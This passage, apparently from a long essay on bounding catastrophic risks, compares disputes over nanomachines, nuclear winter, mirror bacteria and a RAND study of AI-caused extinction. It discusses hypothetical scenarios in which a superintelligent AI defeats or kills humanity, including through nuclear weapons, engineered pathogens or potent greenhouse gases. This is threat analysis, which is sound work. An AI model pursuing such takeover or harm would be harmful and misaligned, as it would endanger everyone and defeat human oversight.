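In July 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed nanotechnology for the British government. They had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-replicating nanomachines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or companies. This was a fair reason for regulators to focus on other things, but it did not establish a bound, because the absence of published evidence at the time is weak evidence about what a much more capable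 designer could do.

The record since then favours the sceptics. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* describes the Nanofactory Collaboration, a project led by Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle that aimed to build commercial molecular factories by 2030. Nearly all its members were theorists. The one experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on the planned approach after ten months, with only a few blurred images of the surface it was supposed to build on. The essay reports little sign of further work after 2013, but defends the project as honest research that did not work out.

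The physicist Richard Jones, who argued with Drexler's supporters in 2005, reports "close to zero progress" in the two decades since. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, he does not call Drexler's machines impossible, because no law of physics forbids them, and he credits Drexler with seeing early that living cells prove complex molecular machinery can exist. Supporters blame the lack of progress on a hostile American scientific establishment. Jones doubts this, because Europe or East Asia could have paid for the work if a billion dollars a year for a decade would have been enough.

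### If the example fails

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the debate over self-replicating nanomachines matters very little to the case that superintelligent AI is dangerous. In their supplement, they accept that any particular design for a very new machine will almost certainly have something wrong with it. But they argue that engineers need only one design that works, and that centuries of failed flying machines did not show that flight was impossible. They add that nanotechnology "isn't critical" to their argument, because a superintelligence could defeat humanity without it. They say this is why the takeover story in their book does not assume that the AI has a general ability to build things atom by atom. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review, notes that "tiny molecular machines" appear in the story anyway. The two accounts are compatible if the machines are in the plot but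 the AI would win without them.

This reply is logically correct, because proving that grey goo can't happen rules out one way for an AI to kill people, and nobody can list all the others.

This reply weakens the argument, though, because Yudkowsky called his scenario a lower bound, and it can only be one if the machines are feasible. If they are merely an illustration, they are no evidence of how much a superintelligence could do, and the general claim has to rest on other grounds. The general claim is also much harder to test, because it doesn't specify a technology whose limits a critic could calculate. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" among the critiques of the book.

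There is also a case for leaving nanotechnology out altogether. The online post *For FAI*, whose author doubted that molecular nanotechnology was possible, called it a "burdensome detail". Adding a detail to a story makes it more vivid but can only make it less probable, and readers who reject the detail may then reject the rest. Drexler is more hopeful about the technology but now has similar priorities, writing in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary."

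The remaining disagreement is mostly about how far thinking can replace experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that inventing such machines mainly takes thought, and that a superintelligence would need little time for testing. Their critics answer that simulations of chemistry are reliable only where they can be checked against measurements, so years of laboratory work would be unavoidable. The Nottingham team's experience supports the critics, because the team met a practical obstacle that the theorists' calculations had not revealed. But ten months of work by one small team is weak evidence of what a huge number of fast, automated researchers could do.

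Reviewers of the book have mostly attacked its argument about AI rather than its physics. Asterisk's review says the book does little to justify its claim that AI will leap from below human ability to far above it. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the book "a daisy chain of thought experiments". The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The failed prediction is a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's dates, but it is not evidence about whether the machines are possible.

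## Nuclear winter and the dispute between climate models

People still argue about whether a self-replicating nanomachine could exist, because nobody has built one. In the nuclear winter dispute, by contrast, scientists on both sides accept that nuclear weapons exist, that cities burn and that smoke high in the atmosphere blocks sunlight. They disagree about how much smoke would get high enough to matter, and their published figures for the same war differ by a factor of about six.

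Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues made the idea of nuclear winter famous with a study in *Science* in December 1983. They calculated that smoke and dust from a war of several thousand megatons could cut daylight to a few percent of normal for weeks and lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Most earlier work had dealt with blast, burns and fallout, which do their worst damage nearer the explosions. The new calculation implied that people in countries that took no part in the war could starve.

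### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city starts many fires. If they merge into a firestorm, a column of hot air draws in wind from all sides and carries soot (fine particles of black carbon) many kilometres up. Rain washes most particles out of the lower atmosphere in about a week, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered. The stratosphere, which begins about 7 km up at the poles and up to 20 km at the equator, has almost no rain, so particles stay there for years. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which lifts it further. Some smoke from Australian wildfires climbed from 14 to 30 km this way in early 2020.

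The soot dims the sunlight, and the surface cools. Land cools within weeks because soil stores only about as much heat as a metre of seawater, while the sea cools more slowly because nearly 70 metres of water has to cool. Cold, dim and dry growing seasons then reduce harvests, and people starve if stocks, trade and rationing can't make up the loss.

An early objection to the 1983 study was that its one-dimensional model left out the oceans, whose heat would warm the land. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported much milder cooling from a three-dimensional model with oceans, and people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn".

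Other doubts concerned the smoke. *Climatic effects of nuclear war*, a 1985 article in *BioScience*, warned that the models rested on many uncertain assumptions about how fires produce smoke. Better climate models largely answered the objection about oceans but did little to reduce the uncertainty about smoke. In 1990 Turco and colleagues still estimated that a full-scale war would produce between 20 and 290 million tonnes of soot, according to *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025).

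An invented example shows how these uncertainties compound. Suppose that a war's fires produce 4 million tonnes of soot, that half of it rises high enough to last, that each million tonnes at that height cools the world by 0.25°C, and that each degree of cooling causes 200 million people to starve to death. Multiplying these numbers gives 100 million deaths. If the true value of each could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, the death toll could be anywhere from about 6 million to 1.6 billion.

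All four errors are unlikely to point the same way. Independent errors partly cancel, as in a random walk, where four steps typically take a walker only about two steps from the start. Two doublings make a factor of four either way, so a sensible range would be 25 million to 400 million. Assuming the worst at every link would give 1.6 billion, which is a fair upper bound if the inputs are right, but a poor estimate.

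In the collider cases, multiplying the probabilities of the necessary conditions lowered the estimated chance of disaster. In nuclear winter, each step happens to some degree, so multiplying the estimates for each step mostly widens the range of possible outcomes.

### The same hundred bombs

In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), the climate scientist Alan Robock, Toon and colleagues modelled a much smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 roughly Hiroshima-sized bombs. They put the total at less than 0.03% of the explosive power in the world's arsenals. They estimated the soot from the amount of burnable material in modern cities, then placed 5 million tonnes of it directly in the upper atmosphere of a climate model. The model simulated years of cooling and reduced rainfall.

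The National Academies compared later simulations of the same 5 million tonnes of soot. In these simulations, about 3.5 million tonnes are still aloft in the second year, cutting the sunlight that reaches the ground by about 10 watts per square metre. The global average temperature falls by at most 1.4°C, which would undo roughly all the warming since the nineteenth century. In one simulation, land at the latitudes of Europe and the United States cools by 1.5 to 5°C in summer.

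*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018) kept the hundred bombs but simulated the fires instead of assuming where the soot would go. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos modelled the fireball, the spread of the flames and the rise of the smoke, then passed the result to a climate model. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, most of which never rose above about 12 km, so rain soon removed it. About 0.8 million tonnes entered the stratosphere. Significant effects on global temperature lasted no more than five years, and no simulation produced a nuclear winter.

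Reisner and colleagues also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed between 9 and 13 km, and got about the same cooling as the earlier studies. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the fires. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), a comparison of the two groups, also attributes the disagreement to the soot source and the kind of fire.

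The two figures for soot at high altitude, 5 and 0.8 million tonnes, differ by a factor of 6.25. Roughly, a factor of 1.35 (5 ÷ 3.7) comes from the Los Alamos fires producing less soot, and a factor of 4.6 (3.7 ÷ 0.8) comes from less of that soot rising to high altitude. For small amounts, the National Academies suggest a cooling of about 0.27°C per million tonnes. At that rate, the world would have cooled by about 1°C if all 3.7 million tonnes from the Los Alamos fires had risen high enough, and by about 0.2°C with 0.8 million tonnes.

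A third group, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, found that either answer was possible. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) simulated individual smoke plumes and varied how much fuel burned. Weaker fires sent smoke only 2 to 4 km up and had a negligible effect on climate. The most intense fires put enough soot high in the atmosphere to cool the surface, but the loss of sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work.

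That difference is a reason to be careful with the figure of 1.4°C. The three studies behind it all used versions of one climate model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In that model, the soot takes about eight years to fall to 37% of its starting amount, compared with two to three years in Livermore's model.

### Fuel, concrete and steam

Robock, Toon and a colleague published a critique of the Los Alamos study in 2019. Reisner and colleagues (2019), in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, answered four objections:

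| Objection to the Los Alamos simulation | Reply |
|---|---|
| It had too little fuel | New simulations covered a range of fuel loads |
| Its winds were too strong for a firestorm | They were below the limit for one |
| It left out the heat released when water vapour condenses | This needs more research |
| It was too short | Most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere comes early |

Reisner and colleagues agreed that their original simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one is unlikely in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities because most of the buildings are concrete. Robock and colleagues had assumed that modern cities contain plenty of fuel. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a concrete building may be full of furniture and plastics. The National Academies found that researchers know much less about the fuel in cities than in forests and grassland,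 and have a poor understanding of how collapsed buildings burn.

The Los Alamos group counted all the burnt fuel as soot and called this an upper bound. Real fires turn only a small part of their fuel into soot, so this assumption overstates how much soot a given amount of burnt fuel makes. But it gives an upper bound on the cooling only if the simulation doesn't understate how much fuel burns or how high the smoke rises. The simulated fires also seem to have burned far less fuel than Robock and Toon had in mind, because otherwise counting all of it as soot would have given much more than 3.7 million tonnes.

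The missing water vapour matters because it affects how high smoke rises. As air rises, it cools until its moisture condenses into cloud, which releases heat and pushes the air higher. Tarshish and Romps (2022), in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, calculated that a dry plume would have to start at least 60°C warmer than the surrounding air to reach the stratosphere. In their simulations, dry plumes had at most half that temperature excess, while moist plumes reached the stratosphere. A simulation without moisture will therefore tend to keep smoke low even if real smoke would rise.

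This is the most serious weakness in the Los Alamos result, though it doesn't establish the figure of 5 million tonnes. Condensing water also makes rain, which can wash soot out of the rising plume. The National Academies call this removal a major unknown.

The groups may also have preferences about the answer. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, and the US agency responsible for those weapons helped pay for the 2018 study. Robock has campaigned on the subject, and his Rutgers University publication list includes an opinion piece called *How nuclear winter has saved the world, so far*. These possible preferences make independent replication more valuable, though they don't show that either group's numbers are wrong.

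### Evidence from real fires

There are few direct observations of how high smoke from firestorms rises. Smoke from the firestorm that followed the 1943 bombing of Hamburg rose to an estimated 9 to 12 km. Hiroshima is the only known nuclear firestorm, and until recently the height of its smoke was very uncertain.

*2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail* (Starr, 2026) describes how a team led by David Romps made a new estimate of the height of the Hiroshima cloud, using the flight log of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that dropped the bomb. Ninety-seven minutes after the explosion, when the aircraft was about 7.4 km up and at least 750 km away, the navigator wrote "CLOUD GONE". A military memorandum recorded that haze, rather than the curve of the Earth, had ended the crew's view, so the top of the cloud must still have been above their horizon.

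From that altitude the horizon is about 310 km away, which puts the cloud some 450 km beyond it. If light travelled in straight lines, the top would have to be nearly 16 km high to be visible. But air bends light around the curve of the Earth, which lets people see a little further. Romps and colleagues used reconstructions of the day's weather to account for this bending, and concluded with 95% confidence that the smoke had reached at least 11.3 km.

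That height is within the 9 to 13 km band where climate modellers usually place the soot. If the memorandum was right about the haze, the sighting is good evidence that a burning city can send smoke that high. It doesn't show how much of the soot got there, because the crew saw only the top of the cloud. Hiroshima was also a largely wooden city. At Nagasaki three days later, the fire covered about a quarter as much area and did not become a firestorm.

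The Australian wildfires of 2019 and 2020 are a larger natural experiment, and satellites recorded them in detail. The National Academies estimate that 28% of the smoke particles reached the stratosphere, give or take 27 percentage points. That range, from about 1% to 55%, is too wide to settle the argument, even though Los Alamos's simulated share of 22% is close to the central estimate.

The effect of smoke also depends on its composition. The Australian smoke was only about 2.5% black carbon and warmed the stratosphere by less than 4°C. Some simulations of nuclear war assume the smoke is pure black carbon, which heats the air by as much as 80°C at some altitudes, rises much higher and stays up longer. Smoke from a burning city should contain more black carbon than smoke from a forest, but nobody has established how much.

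### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies' committee traced the whole chain from explosions to social collapse. It described four scenarios for future modelling, ranging from one detonation to 2,000, but did no modelling itself and did not estimate any scenario's outcome. Its instructions excluded radioactive fallout.

The committee found that uncertainty grows at every step of the chain and is greatest for the fires and their emissions and for the human response at the end. Better climate models would therefore reduce only part of this uncertainty. The committee recommended that research groups run their models on identical inputs, one link at a time, so that differences in one link don't carry over into the next. Climate scientists have long compared their models of global warming this way.

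The committee also criticised earlier studies, many of which had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles. Some had also assumed that countries would use all their weapons. At the launch, the Academies urged researchers to study the range of possible outcomes and pay less attention to extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. This advice makes sense for estimates, but extreme cases are still useful for setting bounds.

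The review is not quite consistent about the regional war. It treats the amount of soot that would reach the stratosphere as an open question, but a passage on the water cycle says that a regional or smaller war "would not be expected" to put much there. That would mean agreeing with Los Alamos on the main point, and the passage gives no argument for it.

In later work, Cheung and colleagues put 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot into a Canadian climate model that nobody had used for this purpose before. They found the expected long cooling, but in the 12-million-tonne case the world was about 0.4°C warmer in the first summer, because the heated air above sent more warmth down to the surface. Doubling the soot more than tripled the average cooling in years 6 to 15, from 0.17 to 0.62°C. If other models agree, a fixed number of degrees per million tonnes of soot will not predict the cooling from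 wars of this size.

Nuclear war could damage the ozone layer as well as cool the climate. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports new simulations by Zhihong Zhuo, who co-authored the Canadian study, in which a regional war severely depletes the ozone that shields crops and people from ultraviolet light.

### Mass death and extinction

The best-known estimates of famine come from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues. They modelled how six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, would affect climate, crops and fisheries, and assumed that international trade in food would stop. With 5 million tonnes, about 255 million people would be without food by the end of the second year. A larger war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and a war between the United States and Russia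 more than 5 billion.

These figures assume a given amount of soot. Xia and colleagues did not test whether the fires would deliver that much, so anyone who accepts the Los Alamos simulation should expect a much smaller famine from the regional war. The social assumptions are just as hard to check. Rationing or continued trade could save many people, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited war could set off failures in water, power and finance as well as food. The evidence justifies treating famine on a scale of hundreds of millions or billions of people as a real possibility after a large war, but it does not support any particular number.

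The evidence that nuclear winter would cause human extinction is much weaker. In Xia and colleagues' worst case, more than a billion people survive. That case assumes 150 million tonnes of soot. In another team's simulation of the same amount, reported by Eos, temperatures fall by nearly 10°C after two or three years and the surface loses 75% of its sunlight. This is 30 times as much soot as in the regional war, but it causes only about seven times as much cooling, because additional smoke has little light left to block once the sky is very dark.

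*The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's announcement of a lecture Toon gave that October, suggests a grimmer possibility, that deaths from environmental change and social breakdown could approach the population of the planet. It compares the effects with those of the asteroid that wiped out about 75% of known species 66 million years ago, though it calls that event more extreme. Even a death toll that close to the whole population could leave millions of survivors, who would have to live on stored food, fishing or the remaining farmland until the soot cleared, which takes about a decade in most simulations.

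Nobody has modelled a path to extinction from start to finish, and the studies of cooling and famine leave out fallout. These studies therefore don't bound the chance of extinction, although RAND's researchers drew on them when they asked whether AI could kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins's judgment that nuclear war is unlikely to directly cause extinction is consistent with the existing simulations, but it depends on how well small groups of survivors could cope, which climate models can't determine.

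## Mirror bacteria, a danger that could not be ruled out

Physicists found strong reasons to think that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere and that a collider could not destroy the Earth. Between 2022 and 2024, a group of biologists looked for similar reassurance about mirror bacteria and did not find it.

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left hand and a right hand. Life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be a cell built entirely from the opposite forms. None exists, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) says scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

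### Asking experts to prove the fear wrong

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. One of their favourites was making mirror bacteria, which might reveal something about the origin of life and produce new kinds of drugs. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes John Glass, a synthetic biologist who was there, as saying that "everybody" thought the idea was cool. Glass also recalls that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists attended.

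*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the foundation went on to award $4 million for work towards mirror cells. Chemists had briefly warned about mirror organisms in *Science* in 1992, but nobody had followed up with a thorough assessment. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman told Ornes that the danger had seemed almost purely theoretical.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began looking into it with money from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In February 2022 he described his concerns to Relman over dinner, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman couldn't reassure him, so he took the problem to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and they couldn't either.

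By early 2024 this had become an organised investigation. The group asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would pose an existential threat. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, at first saw little to worry about, because the immune system can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after examining the earlier steps of the immune response.

In December 2024 the group published a 299-page technical report and summarised its conclusions in a *Science* article, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). The article had 38 authors, including specialists in immunology, ecology, evolution, plant and animal physiology, synthetic biology and biosecurity. Most of the 38 had begun as sceptics, and some had worked towards mirror life themselves, including Glass and Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant.

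Kent and Johnson worried that the physicists who reviewed colliders wanted the machines to run. Several of the mirror-life authors also had reasons to want their research to continue, yet they concluded that their own long-term goal was too dangerous to pursue. This is good evidence that they were sincere, though they could be wrong. There were also interests that favored the warning. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, notes that philanthropies and networks linked to longtermism have been associated with the recent campaign about the risks.

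### How sure were they?

Adamala and colleagues considered the main barriers that might stop a mirror bacterium from causing a global disaster: the immune defences of people, animals and plants, the natural enemies of bacteria, limits on usable food, laboratory containment, and medicines or other countermeasures. A catastrophe would require all of them to fail or fall short. Adamala and colleagues found no barrier they were willing to rely on, whereas the reviewers in the strangelet case thought each of the conditions necessary for catastrophe was unlikely.

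"Confronting risks of mirror life" says that mirror bacteria would "likely" evade many immune defences and many predators. It describes the worst outcome, lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, only as one its authors "cannot rule out". It adds that a mirror bacterium with a much narrower reach could still do unprecedented and irreversible harm.

The article gives no probability of catastrophe. One of its authors, the biochemist Michael Kay, said there wasn't enough information for a definitive estimate, IFLScience reported. The assessment leaves the upper bound at 1, as it was before, though the true risk could be far lower. The article does give reasons to think that the obvious safeguards might not hold.

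Those safeguards are also less independent than they seem. The main natural defences against mirror bacteria may all fail because they evolved to deal with molecules of the usual form. As with the layers of the black hole argument, having several of them is less reassuring when they share a weakness.

### No natural trials

For colliders, physicists could point to cosmic rays. Nothing comparable exists for mirror bacteria. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that mirror life cannot arise from existing life, because evolution proceeds in small steps and could not reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. As far as anyone knows, then, the number of natural trials is zero. Under the formula behind the 3/N rule, the probability of a clean record after no trials is

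(1 − p)⁰ = 1

whatever the value of p. Billions of years without a mirror plague are just as probable if mirror bacteria are deadly as if they are harmless.

The history of ordinary bacteria gave some reassurance about self-replicating nanomachines, but it gives less about mirror bacteria, because some of the restraints on ordinary bacteria might not work on mirror ones. They would still need food. Mirror forms of some amino acids and sugars occur in nature, as speakers pointed out at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), but single molecules don't reproduce. Participants also asked whether mirror organisms, or traces of them, might exist undiscovered. A harmless one in the wild would be the first real test of the danger, although it would provide little evidence about a different organism designed by people.

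Testing the danger directly would mean creating mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which does not require a living mirror cell.

### Is the danger overstated?

Some scientists told Ornes that the warning exaggerates the danger. One argument is that certain sugars already come in both mirror forms, even in microbes that cause disease, and the immune system can recognise both. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, put mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. He had already argued when the warning appeared that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

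Esvelt replies that nobody has made a serious attempt to refute the hypothesis. That is too dismissive, because the point about sugars is relevant evidence. It shows that immune systems can recognise some mirror structures, but Adamala and colleagues claimed that many defences would work poorly, not that all would fail. They also accepted that mirror bacteria might be worse at finding food, and thought that having fewer enemies might make up for it. Neither side has the measurements to settle how these effects balance.

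Speakers at the National Academies workshop in September 2025 made similar points. One noted that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another called for research to narrow the disagreement between experts. These were individual views, not endorsed by the Academies. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, told Ireland that the next thing to check was whether immune systems would fail to detect a mirror bacterium. His centre has listed questions that researchers could study without bringing the creation of mirror life closer, with grants available for the work.

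Until someone does those experiments, a decision has to rest on the stakes. With eight billion people alive, even a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone means 800,000 expected deaths. Creating a mirror bacterium would look like a reasonable gamble only if the critics showed that the danger is extremely improbable, not merely unproven. The same arithmetic would make an absurd danger like the pencilet look serious, so it should influence a decision only when there is a credible mechanism. Mirror bacteria have a credible mechanism, which specialists in the relevant fields tried to dismiss and could not.

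### Is it too early to worry?

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Adamala and colleagues largely agreed that mirror organisms were far off, writing that the capability to create them was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances.

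Nobody can yet build mirror bacteria, but no known physical limit prevents it. Ordinary bacteria show that cells of this general kind can live and reproduce, whereas nobody has shown that a free-living nanomachine could. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, suggest that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, might shorten the estimated ten years needed to build them. International rules also take years to negotiate. Adam Day of the United Nations University said at the Geneva debate that technologies often get serious regulatory attention only after markets have come to depend on them.

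Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe asked people who say it is too early to act what sign would show that it no longer is. The question is fair because a government that waits for a clear signal needs to know what to look for. But it doesn't justify restricting every line of research that might one day contribute to creating mirror bacteria.

### What would a ban cost?

Many researchers worry about losing the benefits of work on mirror molecules. These molecules tend to last longer in the body than natural ones and provoke fewer unwanted immune reactions, so they could make useful drugs. The UK government's *Mirror life* (2025), a note on an expert roundtable, warned that banning all research described as "mirror life" could end beneficial work on medicines and materials.

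Adamala and colleagues had tried to avoid this. They recommended that research aimed at creating a mirror bacterium not be permitted, and that funders refuse to support it, unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. They proposed no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell. The WHO likewise says these molecules are not a focus of concern.

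This answers most of the objection. But Adamala and colleagues also wanted to prevent people from producing some components that would bring a mirror organism much closer, and to consider monitoring purchases of certain materials. At least one such component might also make mirror drugs easier to manufacture. Adamala would stop short of developing it, while Zhu thinks it is worth developing and is still far from a living organism. A rule strict enough to keep a mirror organism far out of reach would therefore sacrifice some medical benefit, and nobody has a good estimate of how much.

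### The decision to publish

Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that it was rare for scientists to warn against a technology some of them had spent years working towards. Before going public, the group briefed officials, including those at the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore. It reached the Chinese government indirectly. Glass told Ornes that they were trying "to not blindside anybody".

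One reason to go public was that private briefings could not have reached everyone whose research might contribute to mirror life. Chemists and synthetic biologists were making progress on different parts of the problem, mostly unaware of one another's work and of what immunologists knew. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that the technical report warned that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns.

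Publishing also let outsiders check the reasoning. Secrecy about atmospheric ignition had left critics like Bridgman with little to examine. The 38 researchers who published the mirror-life analysis asked others to look for mistakes, and one of them, Sebastian Oehm, told Noema that nobody had found an error that removed the concern. Cuéllar and colleagues report that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis independently in 2025 and supported its main findings.

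However, a public warning can show malicious people what experts fear, and a long feasibility study might help them. This risk was smaller because mirror life was still far off, which critics had given as a reason to wait. In 2024 nobody could have acted on the report quickly, and the idea had been in print since 1992. A warning delayed until mirror life was almost feasible would have been more useful to an attacker and met more resistance from anyone who had invested in the technology. Publishing early was therefore the better choice, but this argument depends on the long lead time and applies less easily to more immediate dangers, which is one reason AI developers withhold some details of their risk assessments.

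### Promises without a ban

In February 2025, scientists met at Asilomar in California, where geneticists had agreed on rules for recombinant DNA research 50 years earlier. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that the original meeting, which has a reputation as a model of scientific self-restraint, made little progress on guidelines until lawyers mentioned liability. At the anniversary meeting, participants drafted a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risks. By April, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed the statement, according to Noema. In June, nearly a hundred experts, including scientists and ethicists, met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and also concluded that mirror organisms should not be created.

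UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In February 2026, WHO said that mirror life "could plausibly result in catastrophic harm". In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to set red lines.

These statements show wide agreement on policy, but they add less evidence than the same number of independent statements would. WHO mainly restates the 2024 analysis. A fund with eleven of that analysis's 38 authors on its advisory committee requested the National Academies workshop. Relman helped write the Carnegie Endowment's commentary, and another of the 38, Matthew Nicotra, helped write the RAND guide. Some of the wording has also become stronger. The UN board describes the risks of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high", whereas Adamala and colleagues said they could not rule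 out the worst case and gave no estimate.

Funders have made the most concrete changes. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders have said they will not fund research aimed at creating mirror life. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In February 2026, Fady told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed an immediate moratorium, since a rule against deliberately creating mirror life seemed uncontroversial to him.

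As of October 2025, Cuéllar and colleagues knew of nobody trying to make mirror bacteria. They warned that funders' promises not to support this work will be effective only if nearly all large funders make them, because a researcher rejected by one funder can apply to another.

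## RAND's test of whether AI could cause human extinction

In their May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to describe one. The biologists who studied mirror bacteria started from the opposite hypothesis, that the organisms would threaten human existence, and asked experts to refute it.

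The choice of hypothesis matters because an inconclusive search leaves the starting hypothesis in place. The biologists ended with a warning and the RAND team with something closer to reassurance, even though the RAND team, much like the biologists, admitted that it could not rule out the worst outcome when it considered engineered pandemics.

### Three scenarios

The team examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate on a large scale). RAND (2024) had already assessed six global hazards, including AI and nuclear war, in a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. The new question was narrower. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that the team counted only the death of every human being, and asked whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

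The RAND team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. People are too numerous and too scattered for existing arsenals to hit them all, and the team expected some to survive the fallout and nuclear winter. Existing soot and famine models are consistent with this. The finding also depends on how many warheads exist, which can change. The world had more than five times as many in the mid-1980s.

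The RAND team could not determine whether an AI using pathogens was a likely extinction risk. Communities would isolate themselves once they saw a species-ending pandemic coming, and to cause extinction, an AI would have to reach them too.

Geoengineering produced the most troubling result. The team thought that if ordinary climate change accelerated, people would survive by moving, to the poles if necessary. But some greenhouse gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could leave nowhere habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team kept the hypothesis because it was about AI, and they could not see what AI would contribute.

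Vermeer's summary for the magazine was that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for an AI to kill everyone. This fairly describes the effort required, but a reader might not guess from it that the report had found one physical route to extinction and could not rule out another.

### What 800,000 survivors prove

Vermeer illustrates human resilience with a hypothetical pathogen that kills 99.99% of people. With about 8.2 billion alive, that leaves

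8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000 survivors

According to Vermeer, a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A population of 820,000 is about 200 times as large as a group of 4,000, so it looks like an ample margin.

The calculation doesn't account for where the survivors are. If one person in 10,000 lives, a city of ten million has about a thousand survivors and a town of 10,000 has one. Many would be too young, too old or too far from anyone else to rebuild, and some would soon die because hospitals, farms and water supplies had stopped working. But a lethality figure applies only to people who catch the disease. If one person in a thousand avoided infection, more than eight million would be left, many of them in groups that were already living together.

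If a second disaster also killed 99.99% of the survivors, only 82 people would remain. That calculation assumes that surviving one disaster doesn't make a person more likely to survive the next, which is too pessimistic, since a remote island is a good place to be in both. But the RAND team accepted that an adversary might combine methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to further disasters. Assessing the three methods separately therefore does not bound the risk from combining them.

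Vermeer wrote that deliberate design could probably make a disease more than 99.99% lethal, closer to 100%. The team doubted that a pandemic could cause extinction because of isolated communities, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether an AI could reach them.

### How much a failed search is worth

Testing by attempted counterexample works best when the searchers can cover most of the possibilities. Let q be the probability, before the search, that a conclusive scenario exists, and d the probability that the searchers would find it if it did. After they fail, the probability that one exists is

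q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

Suppose q is 50%. If the searchers had a 90% chance of finding such a scenario, their failure lowers the probability to 9%. If they had a 10% chance, it falls only to 47%. Nobody has estimated d for three researchers examining three technologies, and doing so would be hard. Their failure is also stronger evidence about what people like them could devise than about what a far more capable planner could.

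The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis even easier to defend. A scenario with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone would not refute it, because the scenario would not be conclusive. The hypothesis could therefore survive this test whether the risk was high or negligible. Vermeer doubted that numerical forecasts of extinction were much use to policymakers, and offered none.

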